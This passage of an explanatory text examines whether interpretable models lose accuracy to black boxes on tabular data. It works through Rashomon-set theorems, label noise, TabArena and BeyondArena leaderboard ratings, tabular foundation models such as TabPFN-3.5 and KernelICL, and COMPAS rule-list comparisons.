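For a finite class, volume is the number of models. If the class has a million trees, the best one misclassifies 20% of the training loans, and 20,000 trees misclassify at most 21%, then the ratio for θ = 0.01 is 2%. For models with continuous weights, the volume depends partly on how the analyst writes the model down. A model with separate weights for age in years and age in days can make the same predictions with infinitely many combinations of weights, and these duplicates can distort the ratio.

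A large set of good models would probably include a readable one if readable models were a random sample of the larger class. If 1% of the models in that class are good, the chance that none of 526 random models is good is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%. Semenova and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind, but they call the random sample artificial. Readable models share a form, and all models of that form can miss the same pattern.

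The example of borrowers who default when their loan and income are in different currencies illustrates the problem. The two currencies divide borrowers into four groups, and there are 16 ways to assign "default" or "repay" to four groups. Only one of these 16 rules is accurate, so the ratio is about 6%, which is high by the standards of these theorems. An additive model can produce 14 of the rules, but the two it can't produce are the accurate one and its opposite. If the 14 rules had been picked at random, they would have included the accurate one with a probability of seven in eight.

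### The packing argument

To deal with this, Semenova and colleagues replace luck with closeness. They treat each model as a point in a space, where the distance between two points measures how much the models' predictions differ. Their main theorem assumes the following:

- The readable class lies inside the larger one, and the loss has an upper limit.
- Every model in the larger class's Rashomon set has a readable model within a distance δ.
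- The loss is *K-Lipschitz*, which means that for any single case, two models' losses differ by at most K times the distance between the models.
- The Rashomon set is roomy enough to hold whole balls of radius δ.

The Rashomon set contains at least as many accurate readable models as the number of non-overlapping balls of radius δ that fit inside it. The centre of each ball is a good model, so it has a readable neighbour within δ, inside the same ball. That neighbour is also accurate, because every model in the ball belongs to the Rashomon set. The balls do not overlap, so each contains a different readable model. Because these readable models come from a small class, their training errors are a fairly reliable guide to their true errors.

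The result depends mostly on the assumption of closeness. Under that assumption, the best complex model has a readable neighbour whose loss is at most Kδ higher, whatever the size of the Rashomon set. With K = 1 and δ = 0.01, this guarantees a readable model within 0.01 of the best loss. The size of the set determines how many such models there are. A larger set can also help when closeness holds only for some complex models, because it is more likely to include a good model with a readable neighbour, and one is enough.

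Much therefore depends on whether readable models lie close to complex ones. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, call this reasonable because small trees can approximate larger ones that are not deep enough to overfit. Semenova and colleagues list results from approximation theory that support it, but one of these also shows where a close match requires a much larger model. A function made of N flat pieces, such as a tree with N leaves, can match a suitably smooth function of d features to within a constant times N^(−1/d). Halving this limit takes twice as many pieces with one feature but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many with ten, and nobody can read a tree of that size. In the currency example, even the nearest additive rule is not close, because it gets one of the four groups wrong.

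Semenova and colleagues concede that most of their conditions are hard to check on real data. As an indirect test, they suggest running several standard methods first. If very different methods score about the same without overfitting, the Rashomon set may well be large, and the search for a readable model is more likely to justify the computing time. They also tracked how the ratio changes as a class grows, using trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree on 52 data sets. In all 52, the best training error at first fell while the ratio held steady or rose, then the error levelled off and the ratio fell. The level of complexity at which this change happened was often a good one to choose.

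### From noise to simpler models

None of this explains why real data should have large Rashomon sets. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a four-step argument that attributes them to label noise.

1. **Noise makes a model's loss more variable.** Each label flips independently with the same probability, below one half. The loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, at least one model beats guessing by a set margin, and the analyst reverses the answers of any model that does worse than guessing. Under these assumptions, the variance of any fixed model's loss rises with the noise. The authors prove similar results for noise that differs between groups and for noise near the boundary between the two outcomes.
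2. **Variable losses make the training error a worse guide.** In a finite class, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model whose true error is close to the best satisfies

   L(f) − L̂(f) ≤ (2/3n) ln(m/δ) + √((2σ²/n) ln(m/δ))

   where m is the number of such models and σ² is the largest variance among them. The argument also assumes that the fitted model is one of them, or that *cross-validation*, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data as a test, would expose its overfitting.
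3. **The analyst moves to a simpler class.** This step assumes that analysts notice the overfitting and respond to it, by limiting the depth of their trees for example.
4. **The simpler class has a larger Rashomon ratio.** The proof covers fully grown trees of depth d on yes/no features, of which there must be fewer than 2^(2^d). At least d of the features must be so poor that no tree built from them alone is good. In every good tree, each leaf must classify at least θn more training cases correctly than incorrectly.

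With a larger share of good models in the new class, the packing argument suggests that a still simpler class may also contain some.

With 500 training cases, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 models with clean errors of up to 10%, the formula in step 2 gives a limit of 7.3 points on the gap between true and training error. If noise flips 30% of the labels, the limit rises to 10.7 points. The actual gap may be far below the limit, and a higher limit does not prove that the gap has grown.

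The evidence for step 3 is experimental. Adding noise to four real data sets widened the gap between training and held-out error for CART trees of a fixed depth. It also led cross-validation to choose shallower trees and, for boosted models, fewer trees.

It is less clear whether this happens with every kind of model. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss neural networks that can fit random labels almost perfectly, yet predict well after training on the real ones. In some experiments, as a model grows, test error falls, rises, and then falls again once the model is larger than it needs to be to fit every training case. Critics have argued that for several methods the second fall disappears under a better measure of complexity, though their analysis does not cover deep networks. Classical theory guarantees that small classes have small gaps between training and true error, but it does not imply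 that large classes must predict badly. A model that reproduces every noisy training label has a gap at least as large as the noise rate, and may still have the lowest test error. An analyst who compares test errors might therefore keep the complex model, ending the path at step 3.

The leaf condition in step 4 limits what the proof covers. With 1,000 loans and θ = 0.01, every leaf needs at least ten more correct cases than incorrect ones, so a good tree can have at most 100 leaves. If noise raises the tree's training error to 32%, correct cases outnumber incorrect ones by only 360, and the limit drops to 36 leaves. That is still enough for most trees a person would want to read. The paper also reports that, on 19 data sets, the ratio fell steadily as trees grew from depth one to seven and as linear models grew from one feature to four. A large ratio means only that many models perform nearly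 as well as the best one in the same class. The analyst still needs the tests in step 3 to show that this best model performs well.

There is also a gap between the noise argument and the packing argument. The noise proofs count errors, but an error count is not Lipschitz in any useful sense, because a tiny change in a borrower's score can turn a correct prediction into an error. The paper leaves open how to extend its results to classification losses that depend on distance. It has a separate proof for ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights and uses squared error. There, random noise in the features themselves acts like a stronger penalty and raises the Rashomon ratio.

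A shorter version of the argument leaves out the analyst and uses *pattern diversity*, the average share of cases on which two sets of predictions from the Rashomon set disagree. The paper proves that an upper limit on this diversity rises with noise, but gives no matching lower limit. With θ = 0.01, the upper limit is 13% when the best model's training error is 5%, and 46% when that error is 32%. In experiments on 12 data sets, the average number of good trees rose as more labels were flipped, up to a quarter of them, and diversity usually rose too.

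### Two models and 500 noisy cases

Some simple arithmetic shows what noise does to a comparison. Suppose a model is wrong about the clean label with probability e, and noise flips each label with probability r, independently of everything else. The model disagrees with the recorded label if it was right and the label flipped, or if it was wrong and the label did not flip:

observed error = (1 − e)r + e(1 − r) = r + (1 − 2r)e

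Suppose model A has a clean error of 5% and model B, which is easier to read, has 10%. The last column of the table gives the standard error of A's observed error on 500 test cases, √(p(1 − p)/500), where p is the observed error. The standard error measures how much the observed error typically varies by chance from one test sample to another.

| Labels flipped | A's observed error | B's observed error | Gap | Standard error for A |
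|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 10% | 5 points | 1.0 points |
| 10% | 14% | 18% | 4 points | 1.6 points |
| 20% | 23% | 26% | 3 points | 1.9 points |
| 30% | 32% | 34% | 2 points | 2.1 points |
| 40% | 41% | 42% | 1 point | 2.2 points |

At 30% noise, the gap is about as large as the standard error of each model's error rate, so a bank that looks at the two rates separately could easily conclude that the models are equally good. Scoring both models on the same 500 loans gives a more precise comparison, because only the loans on which they disagree affect it. The standard error of the gap is then about 1 point if A is right about every loan that B gets right, and about 1.7 points if the two never make the same mistake. Noise shrinks the gap from 5 points to 2 but barely changes these standard errors, so the bank needs about six times as many test loans to see the difference as clearly as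 it would without noise.

Model A remains the better model throughout. With 50,000 test loans, the standard error for A at 30% noise is only 0.2 points, so the 2-point gap is easy to detect. In this example, noise hides part of the accuracy lost by using a readable model and reduces the rest, but does not eliminate the loss. The example leaves out the effect of noise on training, which may hurt the more flexible model more and so narrow the gap further, or even reverse it.

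B's true loss of accuracy depends on the source of the noise. If the flips represent job losses and other unforeseeable events, B makes 2 more mistakes per 100 loans. If they are clerical errors in the bank's records, B makes 5 more mistakes per 100 about what borrowers really did, and the noisy test shows less than half of this difference. Semenova and colleagues cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real data sets are noisy, and they suspect a mixture of causes.

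The same arithmetic accounts for some of the growth in Rashomon sets, because a fixed margin in observed error admits worse models as label noise increases. With θ = 0.02, B is outside the set when the labels are clean and on its edge at 30% noise. In general, at noise rate r, a margin of θ in observed error admits models up to θ/(1 − 2r) worse in clean error.

### Rudin's reply to Breiman, and where a cost remains

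In the 2025 reply to Breiman, Rudin argues that the Rashomon effect, which Breiman named, contradicts his claim that accurate models must be complex. She argues that a large Rashomon effect and a trade-off are generally incompatible if there is enough noise to produce the effect and the simple class can represent the complex one well enough. She also broadens the meaning of "simple" to include additive models with curves and optimised trees, which makes the second condition much easier to meet.

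Rudin points out that one of Breiman's commentators had reported the same thing in 2001. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, found that models with 27 to 36 features performed equally well on test data. A large scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had built on the same data. Breiman answered that the company's method was an exception.

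Rudin has sometimes put the claim more strongly. She told Scallan (2026), in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, that simple models match complex ones on noisy data "under very general conditions", because noise makes the two harder to tell apart. The published theorems are narrower. One model can also be better than another even when noise makes them hard to tell apart, as with models A and B on 500 noisy cases.

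In her written work, Rudin accepts that the argument has limits. She accepts that complex networks dominate in vision and language because the labels there have almost no noise. For example, a photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair. Rudin and colleagues add that when a complicated function produces the labels without any noise, the Rashomon set can be extremely small. A network's outputs are labels of this kind, which is why a surrogate usually loses some accuracy. However, low noise does not always mean a small set. Nearly every method can read the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test collection, because the digits look so different from one another.

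A good readable model can also exist without anyone finding it, as with CART and the currency example. Rudin and colleagues report that CART rarely lands in the Rashomon set of small trees, even when analysts rerun it on many subsamples. They recommend newer methods, including TreeFARMS, which lists every good small tree and usually takes minutes on problems of reasonable size.

### When the future differs from the data

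The arguments so far assume that new cases resemble the old ones. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, drop that assumption. They split the best possible prediction into a linear part, which stays the same, and a nonlinear part, which is g_s in the training data and g_t where the bank later uses the model. They assume that the features have the same distribution in both places, that the nonlinear parts have no linear component left in them, that the remaining noise averages zero, and that both models are free of estimation error. The flexible model's squared error in the new setting then exceeds the linear model's by

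E[g_s²] − 2E[g_s g_t]

The linear model has the lower error if E[g_s g_t] / E[g_s²] is below one half. For example, suppose the nonlinear pattern keeps its shape but only 40% of its strength, and E[g_s²] is 100. Ignoring the pattern adds 0.4² × 100 = 16 to the linear model's mean squared error. Predicting the pattern at full strength adds 0.6² × 100 = 36 to the flexible model's. If the pattern keeps 60% of its strength, the linear model's added error is 36 and the flexible model's is 16.

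This is a reason to prefer a simple model even when the data are plentiful and clean, but only if the nonlinear part of the relationship is the unstable one. A linear model offers no protection if the linear part changes, and a readable additive model with curves would carry an outdated nonlinear pattern into the new setting just as a black box would.

### Testing a whole class

Cecil and Mentch (2025), in *Model Class Selection*, offer a way to check for a trade-off on a given data set. They start from the hypothesis that the class of simple models contains one as good as any in the complex class. They fit a model from each class on nine tenths of the data, compare the losses on the remaining tenth, and repeat this until every case has been in the test set. If the simple model's average loss is higher by more than chance would explain, they reject the hypothesis.

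They compared linear models with random forests on 16 data sets and rejected the linear class on 10. These were 2 of the 5 classification data sets and 8 of the 11 regression data sets. The evidence against the linear class was strongest for the data on concrete strength and, among the rejections, weakest for German credit records. On most of the other six, including the COMPAS data on reoffending, the linear model had the lower loss. The results had no obvious relation to the number of cases or features.

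Cecil and Mentch also added noise to four of the data sets on which the test had found a gap. With enough noise, the test found the gap much less often. This is consistent with the noise argument, but failing to detect a gap does not prove that it has closed. Three of the four data sets have numerical outcomes, and adding independent noise that averages zero to such outcomes raises the expected squared error of any two fixed models by the same amount. The difference between their expected errors therefore stays the same but becomes harder to detect.

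The ten rejections show that linear models, the least flexible of the readable kinds, lost accuracy. They do not show whether an EBM or an optimised tree would have matched the forest. An analyst could use the same test to check, but for large samples it requires a fitting method that comes close to the best model in its class. If the analyst fitted small trees only with CART, the test might reject the whole class because CART had missed the better trees.

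## Accuracy comparisons on tabular benchmarks

Cecil and Mentch's test compares two classes of model on one dataset at a time. Researchers estimate how much accuracy readable models usually lose by running many models on many datasets under the same rules. The estimate depends on which models they include, how thoroughly they tune each one and how they combine the scores.

### Ranking the readable models

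*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* is the largest comparison of readable models to date. The researchers started with a public collection of 450 datasets and removed synthetic ones, those with too many missing values and some others, leaving 137 datasets with numerical outcomes and 79 with yes/no outcomes. They fitted nine methods to the first group and seven to the second, tuned each method and scored it by four-fold cross-validation. This took more than 700,000 training runs.

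On numerical outcomes, the methods ranked fairly consistently, and the top ones were EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a mathematical formula that fits the data. On yes/no outcomes, the ranking was not stable, and measurable traits of a dataset, such as its size or the balance between the two outcomes, did not reliably predict which method would be most accurate. An analyst with a yes/no outcome therefore has to try several readable models.

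The study covers only interpretable methods, with no boosted trees, random forests or ordinary neural networks, so it cannot measure any accuracy gap between interpretable models and black boxes. It cites an earlier comparison of GAMs by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but notes that this comparison used a narrow set of datasets and left out other kinds of interpretable model.

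The ranking is still useful for choosing which interpretable model to compare with black boxes. For numerical outcomes, the EBM's accuracy is a reasonable estimate of the best that interpretable models can do. For yes/no outcomes it may be an underestimate, because on many datasets another interpretable model would have been more accurate.

### How TabArena keeps score

TabArena is a public leaderboard that compares EBMs with black boxes, and its maintainers add new models as they appear. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (*TabArena*, 2025) chose its 51 datasets from 1,053 used in earlier benchmarks. The outcome is a category in 38 of them and a number in 13. Each dataset had to come from a real prediction task, have 500 to 250,000 training cases, and suit a random split into training and test cases. The subjects include credit-card defaults, hospital readmissions, house prices and the strength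 of concrete.

Most models get three entries. The first uses the default settings. The second, "tuned", uses whichever of the default and 200 random settings performs best in cross-validation within the training data. The third, "tuned and ensembled", takes a weighted average of models with different settings. The EBM's developers helped choose its range of settings, so a poor result is unlikely to reflect careless tuning.

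The main score is an Elo rating, a system best known from chess. Each dataset serves as a match between every pair of models, and the ratings are the numbers that best account for all the results. If one model's rating is d points above another's, it should win on a share of datasets equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Erickson and colleagues set their scale by giving a random forest with default settings 1,000 points. A lead of 400 points on that scale means ten wins for every loss.

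Elo counts wins and ignores their size. A second score, *improvability*, measures how much lower the best model's error is than the error of the model in question:

improvability = (error − best error) / error × 100%

The error is 1 − AUC for yes/no outcomes, a penalty on the predicted probabilities for outcomes with more than two categories, and the typical distance between predicted and true values for numerical outcomes. If the EBM has an AUC of 0.90 on a dataset and the best model has 0.92, their errors are 0.10 and 0.08, so the EBM's improvability is 20%. The leaderboard reports the average improvability over all datasets, and lower is better.

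*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard as of October 2026, when it had 99 entries. The table compares that version with the first edition of June 2025. Kumo-Tabular and TabPFN-3.5 run with default settings, and the random forest is the one used to set the scale. All other entries are tuned and ensembled. RealMLP is a neural network, and XGBoost is a widely used program for boosted trees.

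| Model | Elo, June 2025 | Improvability, June 2025 | Elo, October 2026 | Improvability, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | – | – | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | – | – | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| RealMLP | 1,569 | 6.4% | 1,476 | 15.1% |
| XGBoost | 1,446 | 9.1% | 1,359 | 17.8% |
| EBM | 1,292 | 14.4% | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest | 1,000 | 21.0% | 1,000 | 28.0% |
| Linear model | 919 | 30.6% | 988 | 33.8% |

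In June 2025 the leader, RealMLP, was 277 points ahead of the EBM, which implied that it would beat the EBM on 83% of datasets. By October 2026, TabPFN-3.5 was 605 points ahead of the EBM, which implies 97%. XGBoost led the EBM by only 105 points, which implies 65%, so the EBM has stayed fairly close to boosted trees while a new kind of model has moved well ahead of both.

Scores from different editions of the leaderboard are not directly comparable, because they depend on which other models are included. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by that model's developer, gives XGBoost's training time as 693.49 seconds per 1,000 cases. The 2025 paper gives exactly the same figure, so the leaderboard almost certainly still uses the old XGBoost runs. Yet by September 2026 XGBoost's rating had dropped from 1,446 to 1,352 and its improvability had risen from 9.1% to 17.1%. Both scores changed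 because newly added models often beat XGBoost and lowered the best error on many datasets, not because XGBoost had become less accurate.

The EBM in the table may no longer be readable, because even the default version on TabArena averages eight fits, one for each cross-validation fold, and the ensembled version also averages across several settings. This matters little when the outcome is a number, because the average of several sums of curves is another sum of curves. A program can merge them into one set of plots, though possibly with more pairwise maps than any single model had. For yes/no outcomes, this merging fails if the ensemble averages probabilities, because the log-odds of an average probability are not the average of the log-odds. A bank that wants one exact set of plots would have to average the log-odds instead or use a single EBM. In October 2026, the tuned EBM without averaging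 across settings had a rating of 1,220, which was 34 points lower than the ensembled version.

TabArena also omits optimal trees and scorecards, although it includes linear models and EBMs. Its leaderboard therefore cannot show how much accuracy a bank would lose by insisting on a model that fits on a page.

### What a rating gap amounts to

To judge a gap in accuracy between two models, a bank needs to know how many more borrowers the better one would put in the right order, or how many dollars closer its estimates would be. Elo points don't measure this, but the improvability scores can be roughly converted into these terms.

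Suppose the EBM has an AUC of 0.80 on a yes/no dataset, so its error is 0.20. Its average improvability on the classification datasets is 22.1%, so the best model's error would be 0.20 × 0.779 = 0.156. XGBoost's improvability is 20.1%, so its error would be 0.156 / 0.799 = 0.195, and its AUC about 0.805. The same steps work for numerical outcomes. The table applies them to the October 2026 scores, with the EBM's typical error set at $1,000.

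| Model | Elo, classification | Expected wins against the EBM | AUC if the EBM has 0.80 | Elo, regression | Typical error if the EBM's is $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,920 | 97% | 0.835 | 2,395 | $842 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,845 | 96% | 0.828 | 2,144 | $860 |
| XGBoost | 1,365 | 59% | 0.805 | 1,444 | $940 |
| EBM | 1,302 | – | 0.800 | 1,150 | $1,000 |
| Linear model | 1,070 | 21% | 0.770 | 435 | $1,363 |

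For yes/no outcomes such as loan default, XGBoost would correctly order about 5 more pairs of defaulter and repayer in every 1,000 than the EBM, and TabPFN-3.5 about 28 more. The first difference is too small for most lenders to notice, but the second could matter to a large lender.

The AUC and dollar columns were converted from averages, not measured directly, and they probably exaggerate the usual gap. Improvability is a ratio, so it can be large even when both errors are tiny. If one model has an AUC of 0.998 and the best has 0.999, the improvability is 50%, the same as for 0.80 against 0.90. Prior Labs found this effect when it compared TabPFN-3.5 with TabFM+, a rival system with a lower Elo but a better improvability. Most of the difference came from two datasets, on contaminants in hazelnut spread and on bankruptcies of Polish companies, where the AUC was already above 0.997. Two datasets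 with an improvability of 50% add about two percentage points to an average over 51 datasets.

The EBM is close to XGBoost on classification but trails it by 294 rating points on regression. That gap implies that XGBoost wins on 84% of regression datasets, and the EBM's typical error on them is about 6% larger. If the EBM had an R² of 0.80, XGBoost's would be about 0.82 and TabPFN-3.5's about 0.85. Even so, the EBM was among the best readable methods on numerical outcomes in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. The difference between classification and regression is greater for linear models, which have a regression rating of only 435. Cecil and Mentch's test had also rejected linear models more often on regression datasets.

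One possible reason is that several of TabArena's regression datasets record physical measurements, such as the strength of concrete, the noise of an airfoil and the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting. These quantities can depend on three or more features jointly, which single curves and pairwise maps cannot fully represent. The measurements also contain less randomness than human behaviour. But the ratings are uncertain because they are based on only 13 datasets, and the margin of error below the EBM's regression rating is 190 points.

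### How tabular foundation models predict

The models at the top of the leaderboard are *tabular foundation models*. A developer trains one large network on millions of tables, and the network predicts on a new table without further training. Cheng and colleagues describe how this works for TabAbax, which came eleventh.

1. A program invents a table. It draws a random diagram of variables and arrows, and computes each variable from those that point to it, using randomly chosen functions. It then hides some of the variables, picks one as the outcome and presents the rest as features.
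2. The network receives most of the rows complete with their outcomes, and the remaining rows without them. It predicts the missing outcomes, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to reduce the errors.
3. The program repeats this with new tables. The first stage of training has 500,000 steps with 64 tables each, or 32 million tables in all.
4. To use the finished network, a bank feeds in its past loans with their outcomes, together with the new applications. The network returns a probability of default for each application, and its weights stay as they were.

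The network first receives loan data in step 4. By then it has learned a general procedure for making predictions from a table of examples, and the invented tables determine how good that procedure is. When Cheng and colleagues kept an earlier network's design and improved only the invented tables, its rating rose by 228 points on regression but by just 12 on classification.

This makes a foundation model harder to interpret than an ordinary neural network. Size is part of the problem, since TabAbax has about 29 million weights and TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million. But the bank's network is also identical to the one in a hospital, so nobody could find the bank's lending policy in the weights, even in principle. The policy comes only from the weights combined with the bank's whole table of past loans, and changing one row of that table can alter the prediction for every applicant.

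Some versions are also secret, which makes them black boxes in both senses. Prior Labs has published the weights of TabPFN-3.5 but has not disclosed how the more accurate TabPFN-3.5-Thinking works. The licence for the published weights forbids commercial use, so a bank could test the model on its own records but would have to pay before using it to decide on loans.

TabPFN-3.5 is convenient as well as accurate. Fitting it takes about 2 seconds per 1,000 cases on a graphics processor. On TabArena, fitting a single EBM with default settings took about 5 seconds per 1,000 cases on ordinary processors, and trying all the settings took about 1,330 seconds.

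### Noisy outcomes

Rudin argues that when outcomes are noisy, there is generally no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability if the simple models are flexible enough. Foundation models are a new test of this argument. If it holds for typical tabular data, their accuracy lead over these simple models should disappear on noisy datasets.

The ratings make it unlikely that the accuracy gap disappears completely on noisy data. Several of TabArena's classification datasets concern human behaviour or health, such as credit-card defaults, customers leaving their bank, and diabetic patients returning to hospital. These outcomes depend heavily on events that no column records. TabPFN-3.5's rating implies that it beats the EBM on about 36 of the 38 classification datasets, so its wins very likely include some of these noisy ones.

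But a win can be very small. Models A and B in the earlier example have errors of 5% and 10% on clean labels, so B's improvability is 50%. When noise flips 30% of the labels, the observed errors rise to 32% and 34%, and B's improvability falls to 6%. Model A still wins if there are enough test cases. A noisy dataset can therefore count as much as a clean one in the Elo ratings while adding almost nothing to the average improvability. A bank with data that noisy could use a model that consistently loses on the leaderboard and give up very little accuracy.

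Settling the matter would require sorting the datasets by how predictable they are and comparing the accuracy gaps between interpretable and black-box models. The published rankings group datasets by type of outcome, number of rows, number of features and similar traits, but not by noise. A rough substitute would be to order them by the best AUC that any model achieves. A low value may mean noisy labels or a missing feature, and in either case a bank with only those columns cannot do better.

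There is also reason to doubt foundation models' lead on noisy data. TabAbax is trained on invented tables, and its program discards those in which the features barely predict the outcome, because the network learns little from them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that many real datasets resemble the discarded tables, and that their model may therefore do worse on such datasets.

Current evidence contradicts the strongest version of the claim, that complex networks are no more accurate than interpretable models on noisy tabular problems, but it is compatible with the weaker version, that their advantage is too small to justify an unreadable model.

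### Later loans and unfamiliar hospitals

TabArena includes only datasets that suit random splits, so its test cases come from the same period and population as its training cases. A bank, however, trains a model on old loans and uses it to judge new ones. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark with 142 datasets, includes *temporal* splits, where the test cases come later than the training cases, and *grouped* splits, where they come from a group absent from the training data, such as a new hospital or country.

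Foundation models have a smaller lead there. Prior Labs reports that tuned and ensembled neural networks, trained separately on each dataset, still perform best on the temporal, grouped and very large datasets. When tables with more than 100,000 rows are excluded, TabPFN-3.5 matches them on the temporal datasets, and also on the grouped ones if it is given the column that identifies the group. The benchmark normally hides this column, but Prior Labs restored it for datasets whose outcomes vary within a group. With large tables still excluded, this raised TabPFN-3.5 from sixth place to first on the grouped datasets. Prior Labs argues that the change is fair because tuned models already benefit from the groups when their settings are chosen.

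Cheng and colleagues also reproduce the October 2026 ranking for BeyondArena, which has 41 entries, including linear models but no EBM. Its scale sets XGBoost with default settings at 1,000 points, a different fixed point from TabArena's, so only the gaps between models are comparable across the two rankings. TabPFN-3.5 leads the tuned and ensembled XGBoost by 264 points, compared with 500 on TabArena, so its expected share of wins is 82% instead of 95%. The gap between XGBoost and the linear model is also smaller, at 205 points instead of 371, which raises the linear model's expected share of wins against XGBoost from 11% to 24%.

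This is the direction we would expect from Lin, Hou and colleagues' argument about changing relationships, since a linear model ignores nonlinear patterns that may not last. But BeyondArena also differs from TabArena in having random splits as well as the harder ones, and in adding text columns, very small tables and tables with very many features. Any of these differences could have narrowed the gaps. Someone would have to enter an EBM in the temporal comparison to find out whether it keeps up better on next year's loans than on a random sample of this year's.

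### Foundation models with a readable last step

Some researchers have tried to keep a foundation model's accuracy and make its predictions open to inspection. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, start from TabICL, a foundation model from 2025. TabICL converts each case into a list of 512 numbers and passes the list to a small network, which makes the prediction. Their method, KernelICL, replaces that last network with a weighted average of known outcomes:

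prediction = Σ wᵢyᵢ

Here yᵢ is the outcome of past borrower i (1 for default, 0 for repayment), and the weights wᵢ sum to 1. In one version, the weight is proportional to exp(−γ × distance²). The distance is between the two lists of numbers, and γ controls how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. If three past borrowers have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third defaulted, the new applicant's predicted risk is 70%.

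The distance between two cases is meaningful only if both are points in the same space. TabICL normally treats past borrowers, whose outcomes it has, differently from new applicants, so a past borrower and a new applicant with identical features would get different coordinates. Miftachov and colleagues solve this by running the past borrowers through the last stage of the network a second time, without their outcomes, as if they were new applicants. On large tables, this roughly doubles the time it takes to compute the coordinates.

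KernelICL and TabICL were compared on 55 yes/no datasets with between 645 and 109,099 cases each. TabICL had an average accuracy of 83.05%, or 83.33% when it averaged several runs, and the best version of KernelICL had 82.88%. Giving every past case the same weight yields about 70%. The difference between KernelICL and TabICL was not statistically significant, but with 14 methods in the comparison, the test could detect only fairly large differences in rank.

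The weights are useful to a loan officer only if there are few of them. Miftachov and colleagues measure this with the *perplexity* of the weights,

exp(−Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ)

which is the number of equally weighted cases that would be just as spread out. For weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 it is 2.8. In the two most accurate versions of KernelICL, the perplexity averaged about 29% of the training cases. A bank with 10,000 past loans would have to look through the equivalent of 2,900 borrowers to check one decision. A version that gives equal weight to the five nearest cases and none to the others is easy to inspect, but its accuracy was 81.28%, about 1.8 percentage points below TabICL's. Here the researchers measured a trade-off directly, within a single family of models.

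Even with five neighbours, the officer can read only the last step of KernelICL, so it is still a black box by the definition used here. The weights are exactly what the model uses, not a post-hoc explanation, so Rudin's objection about fidelity does not apply to them. But the officer cannot see why the network placed the applicant close to those five people. On a diabetes dataset, Miftachov and colleagues found that KernelICL's neighbours were much more alike in blood glucose and body mass index than neighbours selected by plain distance between the features, and less alike in insulin and skin thickness. This pattern is plausible, since glucose and body mass are established risk factors. But it is an average over 154 test patients, found by studying the network from outside, and a refused applicant would face the same uncertainty as with any other black box.

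It also matches a model, TabICL, that is no longer among the best. In October 2026, TabICL's rating on TabArena's classification datasets was 1,405, about 100 points above the EBM's but more than 500 below Kumo-Tabular's. These results don't show whether the newest networks would lose as little accuracy from the same change.

ModernNCA is a network that also predicts with a weighted average of known outcomes, but unlike KernelICL it needs separate training on each dataset. In October 2026 its tuned and ensembled version had a TabArena rating of 1,368, just above XGBoost's 1,359 and more than 100 points above the EBM's, so predictions in this form can match boosted trees. ModernNCA's measure of similarity between cases is as hard to follow as KernelICL's, and the ensembled version combines several such measures.

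GAMformer takes the opposite approach, and its output is fully readable. As Miftachov and colleagues describe it, the foundation model draws the curves of a GAM, one for each feature, in a single pass over the data, instead of predicting the outcomes itself. The bank can then set the network aside and use the plots as it would with a GAM fitted in the usual way. Someone following a prediction doesn't need to know how the network arrived at the curves, just as they don't need to know which program fitted an EBM. But with one curve per feature and no pairwise terms, GAMformer cannot represent the defaults that occur when a borrower's loan and income are in different currencies, however much the network has learned from other tables.

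## Case studies from courts, lenders, hospitals and a power grid

The TabArena benchmark uses fixed data, and nobody acts on the predictions. Courts and hospitals, however, decide what to record, correct their records and treat people differently because of a score. Four much-cited cases, about reoffending, credit, pneumonia and exploding manholes, give some idea of how well interpretable models work under those conditions.

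### COMPAS against three rules

COMPAS, the score that ProPublica investigated, rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Northpointe, now called Equivant, sells it with a 137-item questionnaire. Experts designed the formula by hand, and Rudin points out that, judging by its documentation, COMPAS would be an interpretable model rather than a black box if the company published the formula.

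Many tests of COMPAS use records from Broward County, Florida, which ProPublica obtained and released. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, took 6,907 people who had received a score in 2013 or 2014 and predicted who would face a new charge within two years, as 46% did. Their program, CORELS, finds the best short rule list in much the same way as GOSDT finds the best small tree. This is a typical result:

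- If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.

For everyone else, the list predicts no new charge. Such lists correctly predicted 66.5% of held-out cases on average. COMPAS correctly predicted 66.0%, counting any score of 5 or more as a prediction of a new charge. Predicting that nobody would reoffend gives 54% accuracy. The half-point difference between the lists and COMPAS means little, because each model's accuracy varied by about two points from one test sample to another. Random forests and boosting were not significantly more accurate than the lists either.

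Rudin co-wrote that paper, but researchers outside her group found much the same. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, reported that a linear model with two features nearly equalled COMPAS. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, compared predictions on 1,000 Broward cases. A logistic regression was right 68% of the time and COMPAS 65%. People recruited online, who were told after each guess whether it was correct, were right 64% of the time. In predicting arrests for violent crime, COMPAS and the regression both reached 89%, but only 11% of these defendants were arrested for violence, so a model that predicted no such arrests would have done as well.

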